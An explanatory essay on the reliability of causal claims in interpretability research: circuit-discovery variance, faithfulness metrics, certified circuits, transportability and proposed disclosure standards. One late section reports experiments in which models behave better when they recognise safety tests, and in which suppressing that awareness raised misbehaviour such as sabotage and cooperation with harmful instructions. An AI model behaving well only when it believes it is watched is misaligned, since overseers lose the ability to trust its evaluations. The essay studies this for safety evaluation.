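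The circuit found also depended on choices in the analysis. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task about years, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On the names task, overlap between circuits fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits, which had between 3 and 12 connections, gave a different answer from the model on 69 to 82% of prompts. This low overlap is less informative, because circuits that don't reproduce a behaviour can be expected to differ from each other.

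Shi and colleagues had already turned three expectations about circuits into statistical hypothesis tests in 2024: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand met these expectations, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. As Méloux and colleagues point out, such tests evaluate a single circuit chosen in advance. A circuit could pass even if a new sample of prompts would have led the researcher to a different one.

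### Separating noise from real differences between prompts

Some of this instability comes from the approximation and can be reduced. The usual refinement of EAP, called EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a^k$ is an activation after step $k$ and $M$ is the outcome, it scores the activation by

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a^k}.$$

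This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves in some of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, published in June, instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

$$I_{\text{Cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a^k}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 4 and 1. EAP-IG gives it a score of 2.5, mostly from the first step, when the activation did not change. Wu and colleagues' method gives it a score of 1. They prove that when an outcome is a sum of separate contributions, their score always ranks the contributions by the size of their patching effects, while the EAP-IG score may not. They tested four models by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. Within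 a single template, their method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's.

They analysed templates separately because rephrasing a prompt can change the mechanism itself. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. An average over both groups would describe neither, just as the average effect of swapping "good" for "bad" across plain and negated film reviews would describe neither kind of review. Collecting more prompts would make the average more precise, but it would still describe neither group.

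The difference can matter for controlling a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the model became more likely to use singular ones. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That goes further than the evidence, since endless phrasings could still fall into a few groups, as these templates fell into two. Nobody yet has a principled way to tell in advance which phrasings belong in the same group.

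Training models to have fewer nonzero weights did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. This suggests that the models may simply be reusing the same parts for more purposes.

### Scores that divide by almost nothing

A circuit can also look good on average and terrible on particular prompts. Researchers often score a circuit by its faithfulness, the change in the outcome that the circuit produces between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the change that the full model produces. The ideal is 1. The distance from 1 is the circuit's unfaithfulness:

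$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}} \right|.$$

In GPT-2 small, $U$ was low for most prompts from one template but about 20 for one of them. Wu and colleagues attribute such extreme values mostly to a small denominator, the change in the model's output. Suppose the model's output changes by 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit is off by 0.20, so $U$ is 0.20/0.01 = 20. On another prompt, the changes are 0.80 and 0.40. The circuit is off by 0.40, twice as much, but $U$ is only 0.40/0.80 = 0.5.

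The same division can distort averages. Averaging the two faithfulness ratios in this example gives 10.75, while dividing the circuit's average change by the model's gives 0.75. A paper that reports "average faithfulness" should therefore specify which it calculated. A low denominator also marks prompts on which the model barely shows the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

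Another way to deal with unstable connections is to leave them out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random part of the dataset, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a connection only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each prompt, the decisions to keep or exclude connections carry a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, against any

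$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements in the dataset. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, this covers a single change. Covering 59 changes at the same $\tau$ requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which leaves the search little to work with unless the dataset is large.

On the names task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the smallest ordinary circuit with the best accuracy, and both answered every prompt correctly. On the task about years, it had 75% fewer. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the names task, the certified circuit answered 91% correctly, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the full model. This makes the certified circuit useful for getting right answers but less good as an explanation of the model, because it succeeds on prompts where the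 model fails.

The guarantee applies only when a few prompts change, so it doesn't cover moving the whole dataset to another template. A search with a consistent bias could also select the same wrong connections in every run.

### Carrying an effect over to new prompts

An effect is transportable if knowledge of how two populations differ is enough to work out the effect in one from experiments in the other. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the formal theory. In the simplest case, prompts come in several types $k$. If $\tau_k$ is the effect on type $k$ and $P^*(k)$ is that type's share of the new population, then

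$$\text{effect in the new population} = \sum_k P^*(k)\, \tau_k.$$

Suppose deleting a direction from a model's activations lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points on direct requests and by 5 points on requests presented as role-play. In a test set where 90% of requests are direct, the average effect is 27.5 points. If only 20% of requests in deployment are direct, the expected average effect is 10 points.

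The calculation assumes that the effect on each type is the same in both populations and that the types capture every difference that matters. It also needs data on every type. If users start sending requests in code and the test set contained none, the formula has no $\tau_k$ for them. Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools, and they attribute failures of model editing, such as edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, to unexamined transport assumptions. Researchers can often check these assumptions for a language model with little effort by repeating the intervention on a sample of the new prompts.

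### Predicting correct answers from causal variables

A causal finding can also be used to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs without intervening on its behaviour there. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were correct. For each of five tasks, they altered the prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos or changing the currency.

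Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variables it normally uses for the task. In the names task, the variable is whether the right name comes first or second. The researchers locate it with distributed alignment search, then copy its value from the run on a new prompt into runs on several other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the value is "first", the model should now answer each of those prompts with the first name in that prompt. The more reliably this happens, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

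This method did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two amounts. On ordinary prompts, a probe on the last token predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.955, and counterfactual simulation reached 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency symbol, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. A developer who chose between them by their scores on ordinary prompts would have picked the probe, which did worse after the change.

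These comparisons mix two differences, because counterfactual simulation uses both causal variables and a new procedure. The results for ordinary probes separate the effect of the variables from that of the procedure. Probes on causal variables beat probes on the rest of the activations (the background) in 7 of the 10 altered settings. On rephrased versions of the names task, the background probes did better, 0.749 to 0.665. Causal variables therefore do help, but less consistently than in the headline result, and some of the gain comes from the procedure.

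A causal role was also not enough for good prediction. Swapping some activations in early layers had strong effects, but those activations predicted correctness poorly on altered prompts, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Huang and colleagues report that their method predicted correctness no better than the model's own confidence did. They suggest this is because they know little about the mechanism the model uses to answer such varied questions.

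### Predicting behaviour by observation alone

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, found that observation alone could predict how small transformers treat unfamiliar inputs. A longer paper from the same group, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, gives the details. The group trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

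The researchers used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguish the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Of the models that mostly applied the rule, 68% had such a head.

The researchers tested what the attention patterns do by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models then followed the nesting rule less if their heads were of the type that always attends to the offending positions, and more if their heads were of the type that switches according to how the string ends. Heads of the second type are therefore associated with following the rule, yet seem to suppress it. This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classify heads by their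 behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the prediction, the same ablation tends to make models with either type follow the rule less. The separation between prediction and cause is therefore less complete than the first classification suggests.

In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions. One attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, but ablating the heads with that pattern changed the models' behaviour by less than a percentage point on average. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the parentheses task as proof that such cases exist, but do not claim it is general.

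Their ablations also show that an effect measured on familiar strings may not carry over to new ones. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the new ones, and the two effects correlated at just 0.24 across models. A researcher who had run the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly matter.

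The results of Kaufmann and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues are compatible because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are correct, so it makes sense to look at features that help produce those answers. In the parentheses study, the researchers predict which of many models have learned a rule. Training can produce both the attention pattern and the rule, just as experience influenced both the icon and the likes in the forum example, so the pattern can be informative without causing anything. Three settings (a model's depth, its width and how strongly training penalised large weights) predicted better than the heads did whether a model had learned the rule, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.85. When the researchers tested on combinations of settings that were absent from the data used to fit the predictors, the AUROC fell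 to 0.54 for the settings, close to chance, and to 0.73 for the heads. Estimating such an association requires many models whose behaviour on the new inputs is known, which are easy to produce for parentheses but very expensive to produce for large language models.

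## Criteria for a warranted causal claim

A sound experiment can still fail to support the claim researchers draw from it. In 2026, three groups of researchers proposed standards for matching causal claims about models' internals to the evidence. Joshi and colleagues address interpretability claims in general, Lin and Liu propose a rule for disclosing assumptions, and Kadu and colleagues offer a checklist for activation patching.

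### Three proposed standards

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers name the estimand, specify the class of interventions needed to estimate it, and describe the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, only one of them magnetic. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but bringing a magnet near them does. The set of remaining explanations therefore depends on the interventions the researcher has tried.

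A researcher might claim that head 9.9, a Name Mover in GPT-2 small, matters little for the Mary and John task. The estimand is the average fall in the logit difference when the researcher corrupts only this head, by replacing its output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people. The measured fall was 0.29. This could mean that the head does little, or that it does a lot and other heads take over when it fails. Restoring the head in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, which rules out the first explanation because a head that can do little could not have had that effect.

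Joshi and colleagues also provide a one-page checklist. Researchers use it to state, among other things, which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and which models, tasks and languages the claim covers.

Lin and Liu's rule applies to any paper that makes a causal claim about a model's internals. It has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
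2. Name the identification strategy behind the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of their own, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They apply the rule to Wang, Variengien and colleagues' study of the names task. Under the rule, that paper would have listed three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model finds the name, patching does not activate other routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The first is known to be false, because Wang and colleagues' own search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues would therefore have had to say in the same section that the circuit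 is incomplete and how this affects their conclusions.

The checklist from Kadu and colleagues is narrower and more technical. Researchers should decide which kinds of mechanism to consider, and how to summarise each component's output, before they use any outcomes to adjust those choices. They should record the internal states that their patches produce, since these states determine which mechanisms the experiment can distinguish. Anyone who claims that a component's effect carries over after another component changes should run the four-point test, state in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and measure the numerical noise.

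Another item on the checklist, which Kadu and colleagues drew from their own results, is to match the ranges of values before comparing two kinds of experiment. They searched 185 runs for interactions that are harder to see when patching two components together than when patching one at a time, and at first they seemed to find some in 105 runs. But the single patches had covered values beyond both the clean activation and its replacement, and the joint patches had not. When the researchers repeated the joint patches over the same range as the single ones, only 9 runs still showed the pattern.

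The first two standards overlap more than their wording suggests. Assumptions rule out alternative explanations, so a list of assumptions contains much of the same information as a list of the explanations that remain. The list of remaining explanations is harder to write because nobody can think of every alternative. None of the three standards specifies how much evidence is enough, which probably depends on what someone plans to do with the claim.

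### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu summarise their argument as "validation is not identification". A validation score measures how well a proposed mechanism does on a test. Identification concerns the assumptions under which a good score would show that the mechanism is real.

When Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, their swaps changed the model's answers by 10, as predicted, so the search scored well on validation. To conclude that the model carries the one, they would also have had to assume that such a search succeeds only when the model has the variable. Their equally successful search for a carry of 7 showed that this assumption was false, so the original score no longer supported the conclusion. Testing more sums would have made the score more precise, but it would not have justified the assumption.

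Lin and Liu borrow their rule from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect explain near the beginning of the paper what must be true for the data to reveal it. Economists need this convention because their data alone rarely establish a causal effect. Suppose a city fills places at a popular school by lottery, and an economist estimates the effect of attending by comparing the later earnings of winners and losers. The comparison works only if winning affects earnings only through attendance. If the economist states this assumption, a critic who knows that many losers' families moved to a richer city can explain why the estimate may be wrong, and in which direction. The convention has made clear what such disputes are about, though it has not ended them.

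Interpretability researchers have an advantage over economists because, with access to a model's weights, they can often test an assumption with another experiment, as in the search for a carry of 7. Economists cannot rerun the lottery with the families held in place.

### What the audits found

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, chosen by hand to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on its identification assumptions, although six discussed some informally. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating validation from identification. Three more discussed the score's limits but still did not separate the two. The two papers that did, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are both mainly about how such methods fail. None of the ten included a test that could have proved its causal claim wrong, by Lin and Liu's criteria,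 though three tested how sensitive their conclusions were. One person coded all ten papers, and a hand-picked sample this small can't show how common any of these practices are.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and $P_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

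| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether a test could prove the claim wrong | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a validation score stands in for assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of the papers. Lin and Liu call this their robust finding, but it is weak evidence, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. Lin and Liu also interpret the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coders could equally have disagreed because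 they couldn't see the relevant pages. The smaller audit is better evidence that such sections are missing, because it searched the main text.

Joshi and colleagues measured the gap between a paper's wording and its method. Claude Opus 4.5, working under human oversight, placed 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's three levels, once for the method and once for the language. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the language was at a higher level than the method. Typically, the paper described a patching experiment with "performs" or "the circuit". The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the lack of space in abstracts does not explain the gap.

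That percentage depends heavily on who does the coding and how. When seven language models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42%. The coding rules give "may encode" the same score as "encodes" and place "encodes" on the highest level, although the checklist in the same paper treats it as a statement of association. The percentage is better evidence that the field has no agreed meaning for its most common verbs than that its findings are unreliable, and Joshi and colleagues warn against the latter interpretation.

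### Which evidence each claim needs

Until researchers agree on what causal verbs mean, they can say which experiment each verb refers to. Experiments on GPT-2 and other models suggest the minimum evidence needed for each common claim, and a control that is especially likely to show when the claim is false.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Control most likely to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations encode X | A probe reads X from them on new inputs | The same kind of probe, trained on arbitrary labels, does equally well |
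| The model uses X | Changing the part of the activations that carries X, within its ordinary range, changes the output as predicted | An equally large edit to a property that tends to accompany X has the same effect |
| A component is necessary for a behaviour | Ablating it in an otherwise normal run removes the behaviour | A less disruptive replacement value leaves the behaviour intact |
| A component is sufficient for a behaviour | Restoring its normal activation in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back | The same patch fails when the prompt is corrupted in another way |
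| A circuit is the mechanism of a behaviour | Tests of necessity and sufficiency, joint patches that check for interactions, and success on new kinds of prompt | An equally flexible search finds a different circuit, or an absurd one, that passes the same tests |
| The model is sensitive to X | Changing X in the prompt, in several different wordings, shifts the output consistently | A paraphrase that changes equally many words shifts the output just as much |

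"Encodes" belongs in the first row only in its weakest sense. Many readers will take "the model encodes the patient's gender" to mean that the model uses it, and an author who means that needs the evidence in the second row. For the weaker claim, "can be decoded from layer 8" is harder to misread.

A claim that a component is necessary or sufficient is incomplete without the model's starting state. Head 9.9 is close to sufficient for preferring the right name when the rest of GPT-2 small processes a sentence about other people, but it is far from necessary when the rest works normally. Joshi and colleagues go further and treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that ablation alone can't establish, because a researcher has to specify what else she holds fixed. In an open model she can specify this and run the experiment, but she can't infer from one ablation that no other intervention would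 preserve the behaviour.

Even a component that passes both kinds of tests may only relay information. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence*, part of an online guide to testing interpretability claims, compares such a component to a wire, which computes nothing even though cutting it stops the signal. The problem is worst in early layers, since everything later depends on them. A researcher who claims that a head computes something therefore also has to show that its inputs do not already contain the result in the same form. The guide recommends combining interventions with evidence from the weights or from probes, since two interventions on the same component can share a faulty assumption.

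### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Developers already use causal claims about a model's internals to judge whether it is safe to release. One concern is that a model may behave well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the company's pre-release tests of that model, includes an experiment on this question.

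The researchers used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct just before a compliance check. In more than 80% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and it did not take the misaligned action in any of the 100. The researchers then looked for directions in its activations that represent being tested. Some were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". Others were differences between the activations for paired sentences, where one sentence described the AI as being tested and the other described it as talking with a user.

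Steering against any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some also led it to misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was zero or between 1 and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing by less, and the model never misbehaved.

Ten random directions are a much better control than one, because steering along a random direction can itself change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a single random direction lowered the target outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Anthropic's control makes it unlikely that steering by the same amount in any direction would have caused the misbehaviour. The control fits the paired-sentence directions less well, because their lengths varied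 and the random features matched only the length of the chosen features.

The control does not address the possibility that the directions combine awareness of tests with something else, such as concern for ethics. Removing such a direction would make the model behave worse even if recognising the test had made no difference. The system card acknowledges that the researchers cannot definitively rule this out. They consider it less likely because the paired sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to be about ethics. This is evidence about which texts activate the directions, but a direction can also have effects that those texts do not suggest.

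*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of alternative directly in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen. The researchers looked for neurons that behave differently in sentences where the model reasons that it is being tested than in the other sentences of the same reasoning. They then fixed up to 30,000 of these neurons at their average values from the other sentences. Mentions of testing almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests.

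Refusals fell even on questions where the model mentioned testing neither before nor after the edit. On these, the refusal rate went from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers fixed equally many random neurons in the same layers. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues suspected that the neurons also contribute directly to refusal, so they repeated the edit while leaving that contribution alone. If $o$ is a layer's normal output, $\Delta$ the change that the edit makes to it, and $\hat r$ a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction, the new output is

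$$u = o + \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r.$$

This removes from the edit the part that points along the refusal direction and keeps the rest. The model still hardly mentioned testing, but it refused more often than after the full edit. With $\rho_A$, $\rho_B$ and $\rho_C$ for the refusal rates without an edit, with the full edit and with the restricted one, the total change splits into two parts:

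$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_C - \rho_A) + (\rho_B - \rho_C).$$

The second part, the effect of the refusal component, made up 48 to 57% of the fall in refusals. Feng and colleagues split the first part by whether the original reasoning had mentioned testing. Responses that had mentioned it accounted for 4 to 10% of the fall, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 39 to 47% is an upper limit for the effect of awareness that the model did not express, because other internal changes could also have contributed.

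These shares are uncertain. The refusal component's share was 35% in one check that used a single direction for all layers. The researchers measured the component's effect with the rest of the edit in place, and if the two interact, changing the component alone could have a different effect. The refusal direction may also partly represent evaluation awareness, since requests that a model refuses can look more like test questions. Still, the experiment shows that neurons chosen only for their relation to evaluation awareness can affect refusal other than through evaluation awareness.

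This does not show that Anthropic's directions had the same flaw, because QwQ-32B is a different model and refusing a request is different from declining to delete evidence. It does show that the most informative control would be to repeat the steering while holding fixed whatever part of each direction affects ethical behaviour in situations unrelated to tests.

In the table's terms, the experiment on Claude supports the narrow claim that steering against certain directions associated with evaluation awareness increased misbehaviour on one set of scenarios. The increase was one or a few cases out of 50 on a set about sabotaging research, and there was none on a set about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness", meaning that the model uses this information. This stronger claim needs evidence from ordinary activation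 values, and Anthropic has some. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, even when the model had not mentioned testing. The claim is plausible but unproven, mainly because the directions may also relate to ethics.

A claim about how the model will behave in real use requires another step. Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's two interpretations. The first is that the model may cooperate more often in real use than in tests. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Suppressing this awareness would then make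 the model behave less like it does in real use.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* shows how researchers can check such an interpretation when they know the right answer. The researchers trained a model to write code with type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model against its awareness of evaluation made it act as if it were deployed. This result is informative because the researchers had specified the deployed behaviour in advance, whereas nobody knows the right answer for Claude.

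### When a useful result needs no causal claim

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind uses the test on Claude to argue for worrying less about mechanisms. The test is the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes from the test that simple steering was more effective than complex methods, and argues for judging research by measurable tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

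The Anthropic researchers who ran the test say they do not yet understand the mechanisms behind the effect, but they still recommend that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of safety evaluations before release.

Demanding identification assumptions from someone with a working tool is a distraction whenever the researcher can measure the thing she cares about. For a monitor, error rates on a large sample of recent requests matter more than a theory of why it works. Lin and Liu's rule would not apply to the monitor as long as its developers make no causal claim. Papers about applications already tend to claim less. In Joshi and colleagues' sample, 35% of the claims in the average applied paper were worded more strongly than the method supported, compared with 64% in the average paper on circuits.

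The objection is weaker when the measurable task only stands in for the real goal, as in the evaluation-awareness test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0% of tests but would misbehave in 2% of similar situations in real use. A direction that represents only awareness of tests would raise the rate in tests to 2%. One that also contains concern for ethics might raise it to 9%. A developer who judged directions by how much hidden misbehaviour they reveal would prefer the second direction and overestimate the danger. With a direction that missed part of the model's awareness, she would underestimate it. She can't check either result against the real rate, which is what she is trying to find out. To interpret the result, she has to assume that the direction changes awareness and nothing else that matters, which is an identification assumption even if she doesn't state it.

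Monitors have the same problem with failures too rare or too new to appear in any test set. If developers can't measure how reliable a monitor is on the failures they fear most, they need another reason to trust it there, and knowing how the monitor works could provide one.

### Whether disclosure becomes a ritual

Lin and Liu also consider the objection that authors would fill a compulsory section on assumptions with standard phrases. They reply that reviewers should distinguish assumptions that come with a possible refutation from a perfunctory list, and they provide templates for each method to make the requirement concrete. The templates could easily encourage standard phrases, since authors can copy them straight into their papers. The rule also has a gap, because an author can satisfy its fourth part by naming a finding that would count against an assumption without checking for it.

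A disclosure would be harder to fake if the paper's conclusion depended on it. Kadu and colleagues did this when they called their whole result on the names task exploratory because one registered comparison was inconclusive. Their checklist turns this into a general rule that researchers set the criterion first and report the comparison as unresolved if the data do not meet it. Reviewers can check this more easily than they can judge whether a paragraph on assumptions is sincere, because they only have to compare the registered criterion with the published conclusion.
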